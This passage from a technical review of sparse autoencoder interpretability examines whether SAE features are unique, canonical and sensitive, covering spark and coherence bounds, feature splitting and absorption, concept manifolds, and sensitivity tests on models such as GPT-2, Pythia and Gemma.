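To test uniqueness, an evaluator searches for other sets of directions, or other coefficients on the same directions, that match the original decomposition's reconstruction error with no more active features. Retraining only tests whether a method finds the same decomposition again. Every run minimises the same loss, so the runs may all reach the same decomposition even when others fit the activations equally well.

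Suppose a dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) has two exact decompositions:

(2, 1) = 2d₁ + d₂

(2, 1) = d₁ + √2 d₃

Both decompositions use two directions, so they have the same L0 and the same loss in a Top-k SAE with *k* = 2. The coefficients sum to 3 in the first and 2.41 in the second, so an SAE with an L1 sparsity penalty has a lower loss with the second. Every well-trained run would then use d₁ and d₃, and both would pass a stability test. But the researcher chose that penalty, and it doesn't depend on how the network built the activation. If an earlier layer had written 2d₁ and d₂ separately, the SAE would report d₃ as a feature even though it played no part in building the activation.

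### When a sparse code is unique

The example is a tie between two codes (sets of coefficients) for one fixed dictionary. Whether such ties can occur depends on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Here, no direction is a multiple of another, but d₁ + d₂ − √2 d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. A code with at most *k* active directions is the only one of its kind if

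spark > 2k

If the spark is greater than 2*k*, no two different codes with at most *k* active directions can give the same activation. If two did, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2*k* directions equal to zero, so the spark would be 2*k* or less. The example has a spark of 3, which is enough for *k* = 1, but *k* = 2 would require a spark of at least 5.

Nobody can check the spark of a real dictionary by trying every combination. For 4,096 directions and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, is much easier to compute. If the coherence is μ, every code with

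k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

is unique. In the example μ = 0.71, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. For k = 40, μ would have to be below 0.013. However, any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.033, so the guarantee could never cover more than 15 active features at that size. Failing this test doesn't prove that rivals exist. It only means that coherence can't rule them out.

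SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so two codes can compete even if they give slightly different activations. The restricted isometry property deals with this by requiring that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse code *z*, where D is the dictionary and δ is small. Different codes then give clearly different activations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this condition so that it covers only combinations of features that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs which meet it, reconstruct well and see a varied enough range of combinations must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes. They also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough by constructing one for which any continuous encoder has an equally accurate rival with different active features. That result shows such dictionaries exist, not that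 SAEs usually learn them.

Their measure of how far a group of directions is from being perpendicular is practical to compute: sum each direction's squared cosines with the others, then average the sums. The example scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and perpendicular directions score 0. For a Top-k SAE on the language model Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues scored the 80 directions with the largest coefficients on each input and found an average of 0.183. Random directions would score about 79/768 = 0.103, so the directions with the largest coefficients overlap more than expected by chance.

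They then compared the codes of SAEs trained with different seeds, each with 4,096 directions and 40 active features. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Cosine of matched directions | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Top-k with negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
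| The same, trained towards perpendicular directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means the two runs shared about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical input. Differences between the dictionaries cause some of the mismatch, so the overlap reflects more than ambiguity in the codes. Still, the SAE with the lowest error had the least reproducible codes, although the same design was almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data. An evaluator can isolate the codes by freezing one dictionary, computing coefficients with a separate sparse-coding algorithm, and checking whether the same features are active.

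### What theory proves about the dictionary

The directions themselves also need to be unique. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves limits on rival dictionaries for an idealised network. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a true dictionary of M, that different sparse codes give clearly different activations, and that every combination of K features occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no rival dictionary whose sparse codes also give clearly different activations can represent every activation with fewer than K active features. If the rival has fewer than M directions, some input needs at least 2K. The theorem does not rule out rivals with more than M directions and at least K active features.

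*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six directions and use two per input, while a larger one could learn nine, one for each pair such as "blue square", and use only one per input. If every colour and shape has the same strength whenever it is present, both fit exactly and the nine-direction dictionary is sparser. If the strengths vary independently, the nine-direction dictionary no longer fits exactly with one direction per input, because 2·blue + square and blue + 2·square point in different directions. The theorem's uniqueness guarantee therefore applies to the six directions only if strengths vary, which has to be tested in language models.

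The exact theorem doesn't cover SAEs with fewer directions than the network has features, which is the usual case, so the same paper also proves a recovery principle for dictionaries that are too small. A feature is sure to appear if its frequency exceeds the combined frequency of everything beyond the *m* most common features by some constant factor, where *m* is the dictionary's size. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as 1/i², quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of guaranteed features, although simulated SAEs recovered many more. The proof also assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active features, which is unknown for real networks, and that for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other.

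Hierarchies break that last condition, since every labrador is a dog. Let *a* be a direction for "dog" and *b* a direction for "labrador". An image of a labrador might give the activation a + b, which also equals 1.5a + (b − 0.5a). Each feature is active on the same inputs in both versions, but the labrador direction has changed. The researchers prove that a large enough dictionary recovers which inputs activate the parent and child features, but in this setting their directions aren't unique. An evaluator who compared only directions would count the two labrador directions as different features.

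A sparsity penalty adds to the problem by favoring merged directions. If *a* and *b* are perpendicular, the labrador's coefficients sum to 2, whereas a merged direction (a + b)/√2 needs a single coefficient of 1.41. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in an optimal dictionary under this penalty, no feature is active only when another is active. The SAE therefore either splits "dog" into breeds or leaves the general feature silent on labradors. The loss would produce these outcomes even if the network had a general "dog" feature, so neither is evidence that it lacks one.

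Dorrell's condition also works as a diagnostic. An SAE trained on GPT-2 had no violations among about 14 million feature pairs on text like its training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so the dictionary no longer fit those activations well.

With enough directions, the penalised loss has an optimum in which every data point gets its own direction. The theory of atomic features excludes such dictionaries, because their nearly parallel directions would make different codes hard to tell apart. Ordinary SAE training doesn't exclude them, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a very large SAE will stop splitting features.

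These results all assume that the activations are close to a sum of directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study when training would produce such activations. In their model, a network learns to predict labels that depend on hidden variables. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as that dependence requires, the part of the best representation that affects the labels is linear in the variables. Sparse dictionary learning can then recover each variable if the variables are sparse and the spark condition holds. If the layer has too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a test that required eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, but had no advantage at eight or ten. Language models may well have too few dimensions, in which case this recovery result doesn't apply to them.

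### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Their first test, SAE stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each direction in the larger SAE, find its highest cosine with any direction in the smaller SAE.
2. Label it novel if the cosine is below a threshold, and a reconstruction feature otherwise.
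3. Add the novel features to the smaller SAE and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Swap each group of reconstruction features for the similar features in the smaller SAE. Adding them without removing the old ones would count the same information twice.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features each. It treats a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in a smaller SAE is below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were novel relative to the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding novel features to the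 smaller SAE reduced its error on average, so it had missed information instead of just describing it more coarsely.

This is good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The exact split between novel and reconstruction features is less certain, because the researchers chose the cosine threshold by exploring the data and used 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Measuring the effect of adding a feature is safer than relying on its cosine similarity alone.

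Some reconstruction features resembled several features in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" direction would resemble both "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's directions instead of on activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 directions and was trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four meta-SAE directions active for each original one. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

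The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the original directions. The researchers also gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts closely resembled features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with those features reduced accuracy only slightly.

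These results show that many directions in the larger SAE are close to combinations of directions in a smaller one. But the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and part of the variance it explained may reflect the general shape of the activations. An evaluator can test for this by training a second meta-SAE on random directions with the same covariance. The decomposition also doesn't show how the network computes with the feature. Later layers might respond to the Einstein direction as a whole even if it points partly towards "scientist".

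### Whether larger dictionaries end the splitting

The theory of atomic features explains composite features differently, as "molecules", or mixtures that an SAE learns when it has too few directions or too few active features. The theory predicts that molecules separate as both limits rise. Its researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Most directions in the 512-direction SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, as did about 70% of those in the 4,096-direction SAEs.

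They also tracked features for the first letters of words. The table gives, for each prefix, the share of words on which the general "starts with a" feature was active.

| Directions in the SAE | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The general feature mostly disappeared in the medium-sized SAE, where separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" each absorbed part of the "a" direction, but it returned in the largest one. In the main experiments, the limit on active features rose from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the higher limit too, the dip at medium size went away, which suggests that the tighter limit had caused it.

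This may explain much of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs averaged only 35 to 44 active features at every size. When a dictionary grows but the number of active features stays this low, training strongly favors learning combinations of features. A fair test of whether a feature is atomic therefore varies the dictionary size and the number of active features together, and reports which settings keep the feature.

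The researchers broke features into atoms using the 131,072-direction SAE as a stand-in for the ground truth, so they couldn't show that this SAE's own features are indivisible.

### Redundant and dominant features

Rival decompositions can also come from a single dictionary. If two features have nearly the same direction and are active on different inputs, merging them gives a smaller dictionary with the same reconstruction and no more active features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper compares decoder directions because the usual loss does not discourage duplicates there. Training already discourages duplicate encoder weights, since two features that share them would always be active together and merging them would lower the sparsity penalty.

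The damage depends on how much of the reconstruction the duplicates carry. A feature's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation:

dominance of feature i = zᵢ / Σ zⱼ

If three features have coefficients of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang average each feature's dominance over inputs and divide each dictionary into quarters by average dominance. Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter typically had 1.64 times as many redundant pairs per feature as the average for all active features. An unweighted average would hide this, because it gives a feature that is nearly always tiny the same weight as one that makes up a tenth of every reconstruction.

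One of Zhang and Wang's examples is a pair of features from an SAE on Pythia-160M. One feature was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine of 0.74, but they were active together on only 7 of the 366 tokens that activated either. Adding each direction to the network's activations raised the score of the same next word by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61. Zhang and Wang call this sharding, because the SAE has divided one direction between contexts. Merging the features might need a more flexible encoder, since a standard one gives each feature a single linear boundary. The split may therefore come from the encoder's limits rather than from two separate units in the network.

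They also tested whether descriptions of dominant features are accurate. A language model read a description and ranked three passages by how strongly they should activate the feature, which guessing gets right one time in six. The model ranked them correctly in 61.8% of questions about the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of questions about the rest. The gap is small, and it reversed for two of the seven SAE designs. Because this score depends on descriptions in human language, the redundancy measure is more useful for features without names. Evaluators who weight any score by dominance should report the unweighted result as well.

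### Features that fill a plane or a curve

Sometimes even better training can't produce a unique set of directions. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle, as some models' representations of the days of the week roughly do. Evenly spaced directions can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once. With four directions, the coefficients sum to 1.27 on average, and turning all four by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, as with the round cloud. Adding directions lowers the average further, to 1.07 with seven, and it approaches 1 as every point gets its own direction. A sparsity penalty therefore favors splitting the circle into more and more pieces, and the number of pieces reflects the size of the dictionary.

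All these dictionaries lie in the same plane, so the plane is the right unit to test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. They count a manifold as captured if one small, fixed group of SAE features can reconstruct every point on it, and the group has no more features than the surrounding flat space has dimensions. The alternatives are shattering, in which separate features cover separate regions, and dilution, in which many overlapping features jointly reconstruct the manifold.

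They prove that capture follows, for an idealised encoder, if the reconstruction is good, if some group of *k* directions spans the manifold's space, and if the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a plane. The coherence condition is hard for real dictionaries to meet, since Zhang and Wang found many pairs of directions with cosines above 0.7.

In artificial data with known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that capture was best at an intermediate number of active features, with shattering below that number and dilution above it. They then studied five SAE designs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they added features one at a time and measured how much of its variation they explained. The explained variation levelled off only after they had added many more features than the manifold has dimensions, which is the pattern of dilution. For calendar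 years, some features responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Each of these features can look meaningful alone, though none represents the year.

Finding the group is difficult because its members needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used which features are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature *i* is active and −1 when it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, a standard model of interacting on-off units:

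p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The term hᵢ accounts for how often each feature is active, so Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features. It is positive for features that work together and negative for features that cover different regions. On three known manifolds with three features each, these links clearly separated the groups of features, but the cosine between decoder directions didn't. The method also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracked uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the links.

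Once an evaluator has a group, the comparison should be between subspaces. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimension *r*, their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / r

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the subspaces are the same and about r/n for random ones in *n* dimensions. Take two pairs of axes in one plane, with one pair turned by 45 degrees. No direction in one pair has a cosine above 0.71 with a direction in the other, but the overlap is 1. This score would also recognise the reproducible subspaces behind some features that change between seeds.

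However, a curved shape isn't enough to determine what the network's units are. Work on the theory of atomic features shows that ordinary features can produce one if their activity is correlated, and it recovers shapes for dates and colours from small sets of SAE features. A network could therefore store a circle as a single object or build it from several directions that are usually active in a certain pattern.

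### Canonical units or useful ones

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives the right units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. In the colour and shape example, nine directions work better for switching off only blue squares, and six work better for finding everything blue. They aren't sure whether canonical units exist, and they note that they tested only two language models and no very large SAEs.

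Nelson and colleagues defend a stricter standard. They argue that if interpretability aims to find a network's true mechanism, two SAEs that give different candidates can't both be right. That is true of incompatible claims, but two dictionaries can differ without contradicting each other. For example, they can use different axes to describe the same circle. A claim about the plane containing the circle can be true whichever axes they use, but the claim that "the network has a Tuesday direction" depends on the choice of axes.

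The case for canonical units rests partly on an analogy with language. According to the theory of atomic features, people who had to describe their surroundings in few words would settle on reusable words such as "tree" and "sidewalk" instead of one word for the pair. Human languages do share a core of basic concepts, but their speakers also have similar bodies and surroundings, so the overlap may have little to do with any general pressure towards the same concepts. Better evidence for the theory comes from two SAEs, each with 131,072 directions, trained on different embedding models. They shared about 11,000 features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.7. But that is under a tenth of each dictionary, and the overlap could partly reflect structure in the texts that both SAEs processed.

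Zhang and Wang take a third position. They base their criteria on the purpose of features, which they see as giving explanations that people can follow, so the right number of features depends on which concepts someone wants to explain. This standard is clear, but it requires a list of human concepts. An evaluator without one can still use their checks for redundant features, features that are never active, and the number of features active on each input.

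If extra directions eventually stayed unused and the error stopped falling as the dictionary and the number of active features grew, that would strongly favour canonical units. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs hadn't reached that point, since the error still fell from 1.21 to 1.14 between 49,152 and 98,304 directions. Unused directions alone wouldn't be enough, because training can also leave directions inactive by accident. The evaluator would need to restart the inactive directions, continue training, and check whether they became inactive again.

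## Testing sensitivity: is the feature active on every input it should be?

A feature can reappear in every training run and belong to a decomposition with no close rivals, yet be inactive on many of the inputs it seems to represent. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If those texts all contain train timetables, the feature looks like a timetable detector. But a sample of only activating texts can't show how many timetables fail to activate the feature.

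### Counting hits and misses

In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) of Anthropic distinguish specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, from sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 texts, of which 100 contain a timetable:

| | Timetable present | Timetable absent |
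|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 38 | 2 |
| Feature silent | 62 | 898 |

The specificity is 38/40 = 0.95 and the sensitivity is 38/100 = 0.38. Anyone who reads only the 40 activating texts sees the top row and would think the feature nearly perfect. (Statisticians call these two numbers precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means something else, here 898/900.)

Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four features by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each against a written description, and the strongest activations matched very well. Turner, Jermyn and Batson then tried to measure sensitivity for the same four features. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 passages from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely for its feature to be tested. The other three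 features were inactive on most of the passages that were highly relevant to their concepts. For example, a passage about nerve fibres that fail to grow through scar tissue scored 10 for neuroscience, but the "brain sciences" feature was active on none of its tokens.

The problem here may be the description. The texts that activate this feature are largely about neuroscience books and courses, cognitive science and philosophy of mind, whereas Claude was looking for any discussion of neuroscience or related research. A low score on a test that starts from a written description can mean either that the description is inaccurate or that the feature is insensitive. Other features were active where the main one was inactive, including one that tends to activate on tokens near the word "brain". If several features share a concept, the sensitivity of one is a poor guide to how well the whole dictionary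 covers it.

### Testing without a description

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, take the description out of the procedure:

1. **Collect.** Run 2 million tokens of text through the network and the SAE. Wherever the feature is active, cut out the activating token with ten tokens on either side. Keep 15 of these snippets: the ten with the strongest activation, and five drawn at random with a preference for strong ones.
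2. **Generate.** Show the 15 snippets to a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) with the activating tokens marked. Ask for ten new texts that keep whatever the snippets have in common and vary only in the ways the snippets vary.
3. **Run.** Put the new texts through the network and the SAE.
4. **Score.** The sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

In early trials, also giving the language model an automated description made its texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think the descriptions were sometimes too general. They also checked that the model wasn't just copying the activating snippets. A generated text and an activating snippet shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% of pairs of activating snippets for the same feature.

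The main test used an SAE with about a million directions, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but sensitivity ranged from 0 to 1. Of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they were inactive on at least half of the texts written to resemble their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Sensitivity was nearly unrelated to how often a feature is active (a correlation of −0.06) and only weakly related to its explanation score (0.24), so the older scores can't replace it.

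A low score could just mean that the language model wrote bad texts. To check, annotators judged 102 texts without knowing where each came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the activating snippets. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real activating snippets, and they rated every text written for some other feature as unrelated or weakly related. This is fairly good evidence that the features missed inputs they should be active on. However, there were only 24 real snippets, so the 83% is uncertain by more than ten points either way. The annotators included members of the research team, and they saw only features with explanation scores of at least 0.9. For a feature that matches no human category, the check provides no evidence.

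### Noise, width and the features left out

Ten texts give a very rough estimate of a single feature's sensitivity. If 5 of the 10 activate the feature, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81. With 50 activations in 100 texts, it narrows to about 0.40 to 0.60. Both intervals assume that the texts are independent, and ten texts from a single query are not quite independent.

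By the same arithmetic, if all 1,347 well-explained features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, chance alone would give about 44 of them a measured sensitivity of 0.5 or below, but would almost never give one a score of 0.2 or below. Some of the 82 may therefore be decent features that scored low by chance, but chance can't account for the 23.

Short texts explain some of the low scores. A feature's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and in about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one meant to activate the feature. These texts failed more often. Tian and colleagues think three of the eight well-explained features with a sensitivity of exactly 0 may have scored so low because the generated passages opened with the key text. An evaluator who cares about particular features should request at least 50 longer texts, spread over several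 queries, with some lead-in before the key text.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 directions and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The trend remained after reweighting the features so that every SAE had the same mix of activation frequencies. In a collection of smaller SAEs, Tian and colleagues also report a decline across seven designs, including Matryoshka, which was meant to avoid the problems of scaling.

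These averages leave out many features. The researchers dropped features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in the 2 million tokens. They also dropped features that stayed active on fewer than 90% of their own shortened snippets, since these would fail the test whatever the language model wrote. Together, the filters removed 51% of the features sampled from the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 directions and 79% of those from the largest. In the smaller SAEs, the 90% rule excluded about 36% of features and raised the average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. With that rule applied, the Gemma-2-2B averages hardly changed with width (0.984 with 4,000 directions and about 0.98 with 65,000), so the evidence that sensitivity declines with width comes mostly from the larger collection. The scores describe fairly common features that need little context. A report should give the average with and without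 filtering, along with the share of features removed.

### Feature absorption

The SAE's training loss causes some misses. When one feature implies another, as with the labrador and dog features, the sparsity penalty favours a merged direction. The specific feature then includes part of the general feature's direction, and the general feature doesn't activate where the specific one does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

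The researchers reproduced this with artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 (present in 5% of activations) occur only alongside feature 0 (present in 25%), and changed nothing else. The SAE still reconstructed the activations perfectly, but its first feature was now active only when feature 0 was present without feature 1, and its second had a direction that mixed the two. As a detector of feature 0, the SAE's first feature has a specificity of 1, since it is never active when feature 0 is absent. Its sensitivity is 20/25 = 0.8.

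The same pattern appeared in an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero badly damaged the network's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from that feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

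To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for that letter were inactive. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature mattered far more than the rest for naming the letter and also pointed slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe got right. It rose with larger dictionaries and with fewer active features. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. The measure undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the letter information has moved to a later token.

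This measure needs labels for every letter, which an evaluator of unnamed features doesn't have. Karvonen and colleagues use a variant that measures, on each token, how far the activation extends along the probe's direction and how much of that the main features supply. A shortfall suggests absorption. Without a probe, the evaluator could use the feature's own decoder direction, which stayed correct in the artificial example even though the encoder had a gap. If the activation on a missed text extends as far along this direction as it does on the activating texts, that would point to absorption. Overlap with other directions can produce the same result, so the evaluator should run the check on random texts as well.

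In ordinary feature splitting, unlike absorption, a concept divides along a rule that a user can learn. For example, one SAE had a feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Neither is active on the other's tokens, but together they cover the letter. Before lowering a feature's score for low sensitivity, an evaluator should therefore add the features that are active on the texts it missed, one at a time, and check whether a small group covers the missed texts.

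Researchers use "absorption" to mean several things, so claims that a new SAE design eliminates it need careful reading. *HiPACE* (2026) separates three questions: whether the dictionary contains a direction for the general concept at all, whether the specific feature is active on a given input, and whether the general feature skips some subset of its cases. Reports that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption are only about the third. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that these SAEs reduce "hard" absorption, where the general feature switches off, but are still susceptible to a "soft" form. Sensitivity scores can't detect the soft form if they record only whether a feature is active, not how strongly.

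### Misses at the Top-k cutoff

A Top-k SAE feature can also miss an input because its coefficient falls just outside the *k* largest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity by pairing texts that activate a feature with paraphrases and counting how often the feature was still active. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features, those active on 0.5 to 5% of activations.

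| Setting varied | Values | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features (*k*) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Directions | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Raising *k*, the number of active features, improved reconstruction but reduced sensitivity, and dictionary size had almost no effect on sensitivity. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity rose with the number of active features and fell with dictionary size.

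The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which doesn't fix how many features can be active at once. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's activations into a single vector before measuring sensitivity. The test inputs differed too, since one study used paraphrases and the other used new texts with the same pattern. It isn't safe to assume that either trend will hold for a new SAE.

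Huang and colleagues define a feature's margin as its encoder score minus the score at the cutoff. In their setting, 94% of the active features with the smallest margins dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those with the largest. In one case, a feature fell from 128th, the lowest rank that stays active, to 155th, although the paraphrase kept the sentence's content. An evaluator can use the margin to sort misses. A score just under the cutoff suggests that other features narrowly outranked the missing one. A score far below it, on an activation that still extends along the feature's direction, looks more like absorption.

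The researchers also trained SAEs with an extra term that rewards keeping a text's active features above their competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used for tuning, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction. The gain was less than two percentage points on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and there was none on Gemma-2-9B. The unmodified SAEs had scored 0.585 on the smaller collection of paraphrases used for tuning, compared with 0.467 on the new collection. A sensitivity score therefore depends partly on the test texts, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same texts.

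### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid written descriptions in another way. In each of their puzzles, a judge sees five texts and has to find the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength. Markers highlight the activating tokens in those four texts and an equivalent number of random tokens in the intruder. The feature's score is the share of puzzles in which the judge finds the intruder, and guessing would score 20%. Jedryszek and Crook later used the same puzzle for protein features.

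The researchers tried this on 56 features from Top-k SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They acted as the judges and found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's feature scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although the humans found the intruder somewhat more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, found it only 27% of the time, so the choice of judge matters.

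Knowing the chance level also lets an evaluator work out how many puzzles are enough. Jedryszek and Crook gave each feature between 24 and 54 puzzles. The probability of getting half of 24 right by guessing is just under 0.001, so their pass mark of 50% is strict. A weaker criterion, doing better than chance at the usual 5% level, would have passed 61 of their 141 features.

Paulo and Belrose also used the intruder puzzle to test whether a feature tracks the same thing at every strength. All five texts activated the feature, but the intruder activated it more weakly or more strongly than the others. When four texts activated it strongly and one very weakly, a language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If a feature tracked one thing and were simply on or off, the model should do no better than chance, or 20%. Many features must therefore respond to different kinds of text at weak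 and strong activations, so a sensitivity test built only from the strongest examples may apply to only part of a feature's range.

Intruder detection measures whether the texts that activate a feature belong together, which concerns only the top row of the table of counts. The timetable feature, with a sensitivity of 0.38, would pass easily. The sort eval, described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, has the same limit because it uses a feature's strongest examples to predict which other texts activate it. Intruder detection can test for misses if the intruder is a generated text that resembles the examples but doesn't activate the feature. A judge who can't find this intruder sees no reason for the miss. A judge who finds it reliably may have spotted a condition that the text generator overlooked, in which case the feature is narrower than it seemed and isn't missing anything.

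### Who decides what counts as similar?

Every test so far relies on a person or a language model to decide which inputs belong together. Tian and colleagues describe their score as what one would get from a perfect explanation, precise enough to produce indistinguishable examples "but nothing broader". That score can mislead when a feature follows a rule people don't notice. If the rule is narrower than the visible pattern, the generated texts will break it and the feature will look insensitive even though it followed the rule. If the rule is broader, the generated texts cover only the part that a language model recognises, so the score can be perfect while most of the inputs that should activate the feature go untested. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for paraphrases, since a feature that tracks particular words or syntax ought to switch off when the wording changes.

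Van der Ben and colleagues had one model both reword explanations and score them, and they warn that biases shared between the two steps could make the scores look more robust than they are. A second language model is only a limited check, because models trained on similar text may agree for that reason alone.

Replacing the judge with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together, still relies on a neural network's learned measure of similarity. Paulo and Belrose tried this to save compute. The embedding model separated activating from non-activating texts barely better than chance except at the strongest activations, and its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude. They attribute its poor performance to the small model's inability to focus on the highlighted tokens.

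### Taking similarity from the network

The alternative is to use the network under study as the standard, by finding inputs that it treats alike. This comparison can use the output, the later layers or the weights, but not the layer the SAE was trained on. A feature's value is calculated from the activation at that layer, so two inputs with identical activations there always agree on the feature, and the test would be circular.

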